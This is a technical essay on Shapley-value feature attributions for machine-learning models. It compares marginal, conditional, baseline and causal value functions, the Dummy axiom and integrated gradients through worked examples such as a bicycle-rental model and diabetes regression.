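# Feature attributions: whether they should follow causal structure or the model's own behaviour

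## What a feature attribution measures

A feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number that measures how much the input contributed to one particular prediction. If a lender's model turns an applicant's age, income and number of open accounts into a risk score, an attribution splits that applicant's score into a part for each input. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to split a prediction. One of the most popular uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

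Most versions of the rule return the same numbers when the inputs are statistically independent. When the inputs are correlated, as age and income tend to be, different versions return different numbers for the same model and prediction, and their proponents disagree about which numbers explain the prediction. Some versions reflect only the function the model computes, while others also reflect correlations in the data or causal relations among the things the features describe.

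### The quantity shared out

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with an example from the Titanic's passenger records. The starting probability of survival is 32%. For one passenger, an adult woman travelling third class, a simple classifier predicts 67%. The attribution has to account for the gap. Her sex is the only feature that raises the prediction, while her class lowers it and her being an adult lowers it slightly.

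In general, let f be the model: a function that takes n features and returns one number, such as a price, a probability or the score of a class. Let x = (x1, …, xn) be the input to explain. A capital X stands for a random input from the data, and E[f(X)] for the model's average prediction over such inputs. An attribution assigns a number φi to each feature i, positive or negative, and these numbers together make up

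f(x) − E[f(X)],

the prediction minus the average prediction. The comparison with an average is a choice. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out, asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once someone has specified what the input should be compared with. Some methods use a single reference input x′ in place of the average, and then share out f(x) − f(x′).

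An attribution in this sense explains the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the woman had drowned, the explanation for the 67% output would be the same.

### The Shapley value

Hiding a feature and measuring how the prediction changes can miss its contribution when another feature is enough to produce the same prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which evaluates to 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because the other value is 1. The method therefore gives both values a contribution of zero, although together they determine the result.

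The Shapley value avoids this problem by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the result when it is added. When both values of the OR expression are unknown, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Adding the first value raises the expectation to 1, a gain of 1/4, and adding the second changes nothing. Each value comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 1/8, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 1/4.

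To state the rule we need a function v that assigns a number to every set S of players. In a game, v(S) is what the players in S can earn together. The Shapley value of player i, in a game with a set N of n players, is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the amount by which v rises when i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, for instance, i comes first in a third of the orders, so the empty set gets weight 1/3, and each set containing one other player gets weight 1/6. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

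With only two players the formula shrinks to an average of two differences:

φ1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ],

and likewise for player 2 with the numbers exchanged. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, before anyone has joined.

People trust this rule because of four requirements, or axioms, that it satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), so nothing is left over and nothing is counted twice.
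- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither of them receive equal shares.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Null player: a player whose arrival never changes v, whatever the set, receives zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, also derived it from a monotonicity condition, without assuming linearity or the null-player axiom.

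All four axioms are statements about v, and none refers to a predictive model. This matters most for the null-player axiom, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the "dummy axiom". Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, instead use the name Dummy for the requirement that a feature receive zero if the model f never depends on it. A method can satisfy the null-player axiom and still violate this requirement.

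### Why a model is not yet a game

In a game among firms or voters, each coalition has its own worth, which v lists. A model has no such list. It takes complete inputs, so f(4, 3) has a value but "f(4, unknown)" usually doesn't. The Shapley formula needs a value for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 values for ten features. Someone therefore has to choose a value function, which defines what counts as the model's output when only some of the features are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call this step from model to game "non-trivial" in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.

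One way to handle absent features is to train a separate model on each subset of features and use its prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in earlier work and then gave it up. With retraining, the attributions describe a whole family of models, not only the one whose prediction needs explaining. The methods discussed below keep f fixed and fill in the absent features.

The choice of filling has large effects. Sundararajan and Najmi reviewed the literature and found many different operations called the Shapley value, each supported by citing the same uniqueness theorem. The theorem identifies a single division for a given v but provides no basis for choosing v. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judged that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

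### Observing a value and setting it

The main candidates for v differ in what they let us infer about the absent features from the known ones. To understand the difference, we need a distinction that ordinary probability notation does not make, between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value. A warm day in a temperate country is evidence of summer, but heating the air around the thermometer does not make it summer. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics now used to study causation, writes do(X = x) for an intervention that fixes X at x and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it.

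Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hidden variable Z that influences X1, X2 and X3, which in turn determine an outcome Y. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, that each of the three variables simply copies Z, and that Y is their sum. If we observe X1 = 1, we know that Z is 1, hence that X2 and X3 are 1 as well, and the expected outcome is

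E[Y | X1 = 1] = 3.

If instead we set X1 to 1 by hand, we learn nothing about Z. The other two variables are still as likely to be −1 as +1, they average zero, and

E[Y | do(X1 = 1)] = 1.

The intervention removes the dependence between X1 and the other two variables, but X2 and X3 remain dependent on each other. In this arrangement, the interventional expectation averages over the joint distribution of X2 and X3, while the observational expectation averages over their joint distribution given the value of X1.

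### Four value functions

Write x_S for the values that the known features take in the input to explain, and use "rest" for all the other features.

Baseline Shapley values give the absent features the values of one reference input x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).

The reference might be a row of zeros, the average of the data or, for an image, a blurred copy of that image. Changing the reference can change the attribution.

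Marginal Shapley values draw the absent features from their joint distribution in the data, regardless of what the known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

This is the same as computing the baseline version for many references taken at random from the data and averaging the results.

Conditional Shapley values use only what goes together with the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

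Here v(S) is the average prediction over cases that agree with x on the features in S. This is harder to estimate than the marginal version because it requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible combination of known ones, and a data set may contain few or no matching cases.

Causal Shapley values let the known features act on the others through the causal relations in the world:

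v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Fixing a known feature shifts an absent one if the known feature causes it, but not if the two are correlated only because of a common cause.

The marginal, conditional and causal versions all start from E[f(X)] when no feature is known and end at f(x) when every feature is known. They therefore divide the same total among the features, and differ only in the values they use when some features are known and others aren't. When the features are independent, the three versions agree. Chen and colleagues use the model 1·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature has mean zero. With independent features, the marginal and conditional methods both return (1, 2, 3). When features are correlated, the conditional method spreads the credit among them.

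This literature uses "causal" in two senses, and the do-operator appears in both. A program's inputs cause its output, so entering a different temperature produces a different number. The things that the features describe also cause one another, as the season affects the temperature outdoors. Janzing and colleagues keep the two senses apart by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Setting one of those numbers has no effect on the others, so intervening on the program's inputs yields the marginal value function, while intervening on the features themselves yields the causal one.

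This is why papers often call marginal Shapley values "interventional". Chen and colleagues even write their formula with a do-operator. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put a do-operator in the same place but use it to mean an intervention in the world. They called their own method "causal" because "interventional" was already in use. The two formulas look almost identical, so one has to check what the do-operator acts on before comparing results.

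Some of the confusion comes from the order in which these ideas arrived. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and it became "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory" (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). Statisticians later used it to divide the fit of a regression among its variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions of any classifier, averaging over absent features as if all their values were equally likely. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee 2017) then brought six existing explanation methods under one framework, SHAP, and gave efficient procedures for computing it. The paper defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, it offered the marginal expectation as an approximation, which is exact when the features are independent. A widely used method was therefore defined one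 way and computed another, and later authors could see either as the mistake. Aas and colleagues tried to approximate the conditional expectation better, while Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal expectation had been the right quantity all along.

### Season and temperature

Heskes and colleagues use a two-feature model in which the difference is easy to see. The model predicts bicycle rentals from the season, X1, and the temperature, X2, both on scales with mean zero. In training it has come to ignore the season entirely. With a particular slope filled in, it computes

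f(x1, x2) = 2·x2.

In the data, the average temperature rises with the warmth of the season, with E[X2 | x1] = 0.5·x1. The day to explain has the input (4, 3). The model predicts 2·3 = 6 for this day and 0 on average, so the attribution divides a difference of 6 between season and temperature.

The marginal and conditional value functions assign these values to the four possible sets of known features:

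| Features known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | average of 2·X2 = 0 | average of 2·X2 = 0 |
| Season only | average of 2·X2 = 0 | average of 2·X2 when x1 = 4: 2·(0.5·4) = 4 |
| Temperature only | 2·3 = 6 | 2·3 = 6 |
| Both | 2·3 = 6 | 2·3 = 6 |

The two methods differ in a single cell. The marginal method fixes the season at 4 but still draws temperatures from the whole year, so the expected prediction stays at 0. The conditional method uses the season to estimate the temperature, which raises the expected temperature from 0 to 2 and the expected prediction from 0 to 4.

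For the marginal values, the two-player formula gives

φ1 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 0 and φ2 = ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 6,

an attribution of (0, 6). Baseline Shapley values with the reference (0, 0) come out the same. For a linear model the marginal result has a simple general form, which Chen and colleagues give: a feature's share is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean, here 0·4 for the season and 2·3 for the temperature.

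For the conditional values,

φ1 = ½(4 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 2 and φ2 = ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 4) = 4,

an attribution of (2, 4). The two orders of joining show where the 2 comes from. If the season joins first, it takes 4 units for announcing a warm day, and the temperature takes the remaining 2 for the day's being warmer than the season suggested. If the temperature joins first, it takes all 6 and the season has nothing to add. The season's average over the two orders is 2.

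Both attributions add up to 6 and satisfy all four axioms, so game theory gives no reason to prefer either. Under the conditional value function, the season is not a null player because adding it raises v from 0 to 4, so the null-player axiom does not require its share to be zero.

Whether the season, which the model never reads, should get credit for the prediction depends on what we want the attribution to explain. If we want to explain the function f, the season's share should be zero, because changing the season would leave the output at 6. If we want to explain the correlations in the data, the season should get some credit, because an analyst who knew only the season would already expect a prediction of 4. If we want to explain the causal relations in the world, the season should also get credit, because it warms the air and so affects the prediction through the temperature.

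In this example the last two both seem to favour the season, so they are easy to confuse. But the conditional calculation used only the average temperature for a given season, and no information about which feature causes the other. It would return (2, 4) for any two features with the same correlation, even if neither affected the other, in which case the causal Shapley values would be (0, 6).

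## The Dummy axiom and how Shapley values break it

In the bicycle example, conditional Shapley values gave the season 2 of the 6 units, although the model makes no use of the season. Critics of conditional values treat such a result as an error, and the principle they appeal to is the Dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi state it in two steps. A feature i is a dummy in f if, for any two values xi and xi′ of that feature and every combination of values of the other features,

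f(xi, x_rest) = f(xi′, x_rest).

A dummy feature is one that the model does not reference. An attribution method satisfies Dummy if it gives every dummy feature an attribution of zero.

A feature is a dummy only if changing it leaves the model's output unchanged for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that never occur. Confirming that the season is a dummy in f = 2·x2, where x2 is temperature, requires comparing the output for a hot midsummer day with the output for an equally hot midwinter day, even if the records contain no such winter day.

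### One name for two requirements

The null-player axiom resembles Dummy, but it applies to players that don't affect v, whereas Dummy applies to features that don't affect f.

Whether a dummy in f is also a null player in v depends on the value function. Suppose f does not depend on feature i. In the baseline version, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) are outputs of f for two inputs that differ only in feature i. They are therefore equal, so feature i is a null player and receives zero. The marginal version averages these outputs over many reference inputs. The two outputs are equal for each reference input, so their averages are equal too.

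Conditional Shapley values can break Dummy because adding feature i to the known features narrows the average to cases that also agree with x on feature i. If feature i is correlated with something the model does use, those cases can have a different average prediction. Feature i then changes v without changing f. Causal Shapley values also break Dummy when an unused feature causes a used one, as the season does.

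Sundararajan and Najmi say the problem arises because "there are two functions at work here". In the games for which Shapley devised his rule, v was the only function, and there was no data distribution for it to depend on.

The literature does not name the two requirements consistently, which makes them easy to confuse. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses "Dummy" for the requirement on v. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) uses "Null player" for the requirement on the function that a network implements. Janzing and colleagues call that second requirement "Sensitivity", and Sarpong and Commey list "Dummy / Null Player" as a single axiom. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the requirement on v as a guarantee for a feature "completely disconnected from the model's output". For conditional values, that is true only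 if "disconnected" also rules out correlation with the features the model uses. A reader told that a method satisfies the dummy axiom therefore has to check whether the axiom applies to v or to the model's function.

A zero attribution also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because Dummy only requires that unused features get zero. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, give the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. For the input (1, −0.7), the marginal Shapley value of the first feature is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0, because the feature's own effect contributes 0.4 and its share of the interaction with the second feature contributes −0.4.

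### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues give the smallest example of a broken Dummy axiom. The model has two binary inputs and returns the first:

f(x1, x2) = x1.

In the data the two features always agree. Both are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half, so the average prediction is 1/2. The second feature is a dummy. The two value functions are:

| Features known | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
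|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | x1 | x1 |
| Second only | x2, which equals x1 | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Under the conditional version, anyone who knows the second feature also knows the first, and therefore the prediction. Under the marginal version, the first input is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the second is fixed.

The two-player formula gives the second feature a conditional value of

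φ2 = ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x1 − x1) = x1/2 − 1/4.

That is 1/4 when both features are 1, and −1/4 when both are 0. The first feature gets the same amount, so the two split the total of x1 − ½ evenly. The second feature's marginal Shapley value is ½(½ − ½) + ½(x1 − x1) = 0, so the first feature gets the whole total.

As in the bicycle example, the null-player axiom does not require a zero attribution here, because knowing the second feature moves v from ½ to x2. Janzing and colleagues accept this but add that "we certainly care about 'sensitivity for f'", for a causal reason that the next section explains.

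The example also shows that a method can satisfy Dummy only by running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1). Suppose a second model returns x2 instead of x1. The two models give the same output on every input that can occur. Conditional Shapley values use only those outputs, so they split the credit evenly for both models. But Dummy and efficiency together require all the credit to go to the first feature under one model and to the second feature under the other. No method that uses only the inputs that occur can do this for both models, because their outputs there are identical. Hiabu and colleagues make the same point more generally. They argue that explanations deduced only from the region where there are data rest on the correlations among the features, and can give credit to a feature with no effect on the output.

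### An unused feature with half the credit

The features do not have to be copies of each other for an unused feature to receive a large share. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = y² with two features, x and y, and three possible inputs:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (very small) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The input to explain is (5, 5). The model predicts 25 for it and about 2.5 on average, so the attributions must add up to 22.5. Only one row has x = 5, and it is also the only row with y = 5, so knowing either feature identifies the row and raises the expected prediction to 25. The first feature added therefore gets all 22.5 and the second gets nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature's conditional Shapley value is 11.25. Marginal Shapley values give x nothing and y the whole 22.5.

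The credit that x receives is specific to this input. For the input (1, 2), knowing that x = 1 leaves the expected prediction at about 2.5, so x receives approximately zero credit. An unused feature can thus receive half the credit for one of a model's predictions and almost none for another.

Conditional values computed from the raw data give all features equal shares, as they do at (5, 5), whenever every value in the input is unique in the data. This holds for any model, because any single feature then identifies the row. It happens often with continuous measurements, since two people rarely have exactly the same blood pressure to several decimal places.

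Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its coefficients to exactly zero, on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. It uses three of the ten available features: body mass index (with a coefficient of 399), blood pressure (4.9) and one blood serum measurement (291). The other seven, including age and sex, are dummies. Conditional Shapley values nevertheless gave them non-zero attributions, while baseline Shapley values gave them zero.

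Some of that credit reflects real correlations, and some arises only because few patients share exact values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data would give all ten features identical shares. They tried to reduce the problem by averaging over patients with similar as well as identical values, but the attributions then changed with how similar the patients had to be. The experiment is good evidence that conditional values are unstable when computed from raw data, but weaker evidence about the effect of correlation alone.

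Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 25,535 people from a national health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They estimated the conditional expectations by treating the features as jointly normal, which needs no exact matches. Body mass index still received credit, and the other features' shares were lower than when the calculation excluded body mass index.

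So a conditional attribution depends on which unused features the analyst includes in the calculation. In Janzing's example, the first feature's attribution is x1 − ½ if the second feature is left out, half that if it is included, and a third if another copy is added. Marginal attributions do not have this problem. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that removing null players leaves every other player's Shapley value unchanged, and under the marginal version every unused feature is a null player. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that this also reduces computation, because only the features that appear in the model matter.

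Sundararajan and Najmi worry most about fairness audits. A conditional attribution may still give a large share to a feature that a model is forbidden to use and does not use, which could lead an auditor to conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Chen and colleagues think the same behaviour could help detect models that rely on substitutes for a forbidden feature, and they deny that Dummy is always desirable.

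### Linearity, monotonicity and symmetry

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that conditional Shapley values break several other axioms when these apply to f. The charges are not equally strong.

Linearity, applied to models, requires each feature's attribution for a sum of two models to equal the sum of its attributions for the separate models. The supposed counterexample takes the three inputs above and adds a second model, f = x. For the combined model y² + x, the prediction at (5, 5) is 30 and the average is about 3.5, so each feature gets 26.5/2 = 13.25. For the separate models, Sundararajan and Najmi treat y² as a function of y alone, which gives y the full 22.5, and x as a function of x alone, which gives y nothing. Since 22.5 + 0 is not 13.25, they conclude that linearity fails.

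But the comparison changes the set of players, from one in each separate model to two in the combined model. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model. In the second model, the total to divide is 5 − 1 = 4, and y gets 2. These add up to 13.25, which is what y gets from the combined model.

Conditional Shapley values cannot violate linearity if the list of features and the distribution are fixed. The conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so v for the combined model is the sum of the two separate v's, and the Shapley value is linear in v. The mismatch appears because adding the unused x to the first game cuts y's share from 22.5 to 11.25, which is the failure of Dummy again. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data for an ensemble of two small decision trees. Those too can only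 arise if the list of features or the distribution changes between the single trees and the ensemble. A tree of depth two splits on at most three features, so explaining each tree by its own features alone would be enough to produce them.

The criticism about monotonicity is better founded. Demand monotonicity requires that if f never decreases as a feature rises, then raising that feature's value should not lower its attribution. Consider f = 100·x + y with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional value of y falls from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which adds 100 to the prediction, and y gets some of the credit. When y = 1, x may be either 0 or 1, and that credit disappears. The marginal values of y for the same two inputs rise from −0.67 to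 0.33. The model does use y here, so Dummy does not apply, but the cause is the same, since y receives credit for the information it carries about x.

Symmetry, applied to models, requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output of f and they have the same value and the same reference value. Let f = x + y, where x and y are independent, so correlation plays no part in the example. Each feature is either 1 or 2; x is 2 with probability p, and y is 2 with probability q. For the input (2, 2), x gets 1 − p and y gets 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.9, although the features are interchangeable in the model and both have the value 2.

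Janzing and colleagues reply that the shares should differ. The attribution explains a deviation from the average, and the value that lies farther from its own average contributes more to it. A value of 2 is normal for x but unusual for y. They add that a feature exactly at its average contributes nothing to the deviation. This answers the objection, because the axiom requires equal reference values and two features with different averages do not have them. Since the features are independent, marginal and conditional values agree here, so the example is not evidence for either.

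### A uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley values

Shapley's theorem gives a unique division for each v. Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a theorem that starts from the model f and therefore also determines how to build v. They found one in the economics of cost sharing, where users who demand different amounts of a service have to split the total cost. The cost function corresponds to the model, and the amounts demanded correspond to the feature values.

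According to their result, baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies the following axioms, all stated on f, together with some technical conditions:

- Dummy, linearity, symmetry and demand monotonicity, as described above.
- Affine scale invariance: a change in a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions the same, so it makes no difference whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
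- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Their statement of the result for models omits efficiency, but the proof relies on a cost-sharing theorem that includes it. Efficiency is necessary because the baseline Shapley values would still satisfy the other five axioms if they were all doubled.

The proof turns any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. First it shifts and, where necessary, flips each feature so that the reference becomes zero and the input has no negative values. Scale invariance guarantees that this doesn't change the attributions. Next it adds a linear function steep enough that the sum increases in every feature. The model is then the difference between two increasing functions, the sum and the linear function, and by linearity its attributions are the differences between theirs. Each increasing function counts as a cost function, so the theorem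 from economics determines its cost shares. The argument requires f to have bounded derivatives, which excludes decision trees because their output jumps, although one can still compute baseline Shapley values for them.

Each of these axioms helps determine the attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a rule that satisfies every axiom of the original theorem except linearity. In a linear model, this rule gives the same share to every feature whose value differs from its mean, whether its coefficient is large or small.

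If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the same approach singles out a different method. Proportionality says that if f depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. The method is integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for neural networks:

IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

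Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the input in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up the part of the change in output due to each feature. Baseline Shapley values switch the features from reference to input one at a time, in every order. Both methods satisfy Dummy. If f does not depend on a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero all along the line, and switching the feature never changes the output.

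Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients can give very different attributions for the function f = min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1, so each baseline Shapley value is ½. Along the straight line from reference to input, the output always equals x1, so integrated gradients give x1 the whole unit and x2 nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function with the input (5, 1) and report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own formula again gives each feature ½.

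Dummy and the other axioms the methods share don't determine which of the two to use. Dummy doesn't help because neither feature is a dummy in min. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes every method, for smooth functions, that satisfies Dummy, linearity, efficiency and a weak positivity condition. Each of these methods averages over paths from the reference to the input along which no feature reverses direction. Baseline Shapley values average over n! such paths, integrated gradients use one, and infinitely many other mixtures satisfy the same conditions.

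Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also report that Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proof for integrated gradients has been criticised because results from cost sharing do not carry over easily to machine-learning models. They prove uniqueness again from other sets of axioms. The theorem for baseline Shapley values relies on the same step from models to cost sharing, so its technical conditions also deserve some caution.

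In practice the two methods often give similar numbers. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that the methods agree exactly for additive models and for simple products of features. In their simulations with small neural networks, the differences were "not excessively big". They recommend baseline Shapley values mainly because these also work for decision trees.

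### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem has not ended the disagreement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the step from a model to a game as "a source of controversy". Someone who prefers conditional values can accept the proof but reject its premises. Dummy, symmetry and demand monotonicity are all statements about f, and they are compelling if the goal is to explain f. But an analyst who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction has no reason to require that the season get an attribution of zero, because the season does carry some information.

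The game-level axioms are sensible demands on a measure of information, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they reply that, for the conditional value function, these axioms "have no natural interpretation". Under the conditional version, a null player is a feature that never changes the expected prediction, whatever else one already knows, so it should receive zero. Symmetric players are, in the words of *Asymmetric Shapley values*, "identically informative of the model's prediction", so they should receive equal shares.

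Tests of attribution methods can contain the same premise. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the correct label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Because training does not guarantee that a network uses every informative feature, they then set the weights of their test networks by hand. This told them which pixels each network used, and they scored attribution methods against those pixels. That is the right test for an explanation of the network, but an explanation of the images would score lower because it would also credit the central objects.

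Accepting Dummy still leaves a choice of method and reference input, because marginal Shapley values satisfy it, and so do baseline Shapley values for every reference input. The choice of reference can change an attribution's sign. For the bicycle model and the input (4, 3), the reference (0, 0) gives the temperature an attribution of 6, while a hotter reference day, (0, 5), gives it 2·(3 − 5) = −4. The season gets zero both times, as Dummy requires.

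Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change, such as education. Age then gets zero credit, however heavily the model uses it. Where no single reference stands out, they suggest averaging over many.

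The average in turn depends on how the references are drawn. Suppose f = x1·x2, where the two binary features are always equal and each value is equally likely, and the input is (1, 1). If the references are whole rows of the data, the average prediction is 0.5 and each feature gets 0.25. Some methods instead draw each feature separately, which breaks the correlation between them. The average is then 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375. Both procedures satisfy Dummy, but the total divided between the features is 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second.

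## The argument for explaining the model's own behaviour

Dummy persuades only someone who already wants to explain the function f. Janzing and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different route, which starts from causation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The question is why this program returned this output for this input.
2. The program's inputs are the causes of its output.
3. To find out how much a cause matters, one has to set it to a value and see how the effect changes. Observing cases in which it happens to have that value is not enough.
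4. Anyone who runs the program can set one input while the real feature behind it, and all the other inputs, stay as they are.

On this argument, when some inputs are fixed, the others should be drawn from their joint distribution in the data, regardless of the fixed values. This gives the marginal value function.

Janzing and colleagues admit that the second premise "seems trivial", but they state it because causation in the world may run the other way. In a patient, flu causes fever, but in a program that takes the patient's temperature and returns the probability of flu, the temperature entered causes the probability returned. The output Y in this argument is always the number the program returns, not the patient's actual condition.

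### Real features and program inputs

The derivation of the marginal value function relies on Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and program inputs. R_j is the real feature of the object, such as the patient's temperature, and X_j is the number the program receives. In normal use, X_j is a copy of R_j. The real features may influence one another or share common causes in any way. Each input depends only on its own real feature, so the inputs do not influence one another. The output depends only on the inputs.

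Now let T be the set of inputs that someone fixes at the values x_T. Since Y = f(X), the expected output is an average of f over the values that the remaining inputs can take:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ f(x_T, x_rest) · P(x_rest | do(X_T = x_T)).

Fixing X_T by hand cuts the link between these inputs and their real features. The real features do not change, and the remaining inputs go on copying theirs. Their distribution is therefore the same as before:

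P(x_rest | do(X_T = x_T)) = P(x_rest).

Putting this into the sum gives

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ f(x_T, x_rest) · P(x_rest) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

which is the marginal value function. If we only observed that X_T = x_T, the link would remain intact, and the average would have to use P(x_rest | x_T), as the conditional version does.

The derivation also favours drawing the references for f = x1·x2 as whole rows of the data, rather than drawing each feature's value separately. The inputs that have not been fixed still copy the features of a single object, so they remain correlated with one another, and the references must preserve those correlations.

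The argument for marginal values is therefore also causal, although only its opponents call their attributions causal. It relies on a single causal fact about what happens inside the computer, that the inputs determine the output, and needs no graph of how the season, the temperature or anything else in the world are related.

Explaining the model's own behaviour avoids a common objection to causal arguments. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) warns that these arguments often rest on strong assumptions that are hard to verify, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. This is a serious problem for anyone estimating causal effects in the world from data. But a model is a program that computes its output from its inputs alone. A hidden common cause of the features can affect the output only through those inputs, which are all recorded, and an analyst who doubts the predicted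 effect of an intervention can run the program to check.

The same work also objects that a model's outputs far from the data are subjective, because no data can confirm them. But a trained model does return a definite number for such inputs. The objection is about whether that number is worth knowing, which is the problem of off-manifold inputs discussed in the next section.

### Quantitative input influence

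Janzing and colleagues say that an earlier work already contained all their ideas, at least implicitly. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick proposed measuring an input's influence by replacing the input with a random value and recording how the output changes.

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" gives the example of a program that helps a moving company hire. Its inputs include gender and weight-lifting ability, which are correlated with each other and with the program's decisions. It matters legally which one the program uses, because an American employer accused of discrimination may be able to defend a strength test as a business necessity. Suppose the program approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces the gender field in every woman's record with a random value, and the number of women approved does not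 change. When the analyst randomizes weight-lifting ability instead, the number rises. This shows that the program uses weight-lifting ability and does not use gender, which the correlation between gender and hiring could not have shown.

In general, the influence of input i on some quantity Q is

Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn at random).

Changing one input at a time can fail to reveal any influence, as in the expression "1 OR 1", where changing either input leaves the result at 1. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only for people who are old and have a high income, and we want to explain its output for someone who is young and has a low income. Changing only the age leaves the output at 0, and so does changing only the income. Datta and colleagues evaluated 19,537 people from a data set of personal records used to predict income, and found that for more than half of them, no single input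 had any influence on the classification.

Redrawing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that act together, so the method also redraws sets of inputs from their joint distribution and uses the Shapley value to divide the resulting influence among them. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for people who are both old and rich, and 20% of the population is both. For a young, poor person, redrawing age or income alone leaves the output at 0, but redrawing both raises the expected output to 0.2. The person's output is 0.2 below the average, and age and income get −0.1 each.

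This procedure starts from the complete input and randomises its features one at a time, whereas marginal Shapley values start from a random input and fix its features. Both give the same attributions. Each feature makes the same difference when the features are fixed in one order as when they are randomised in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

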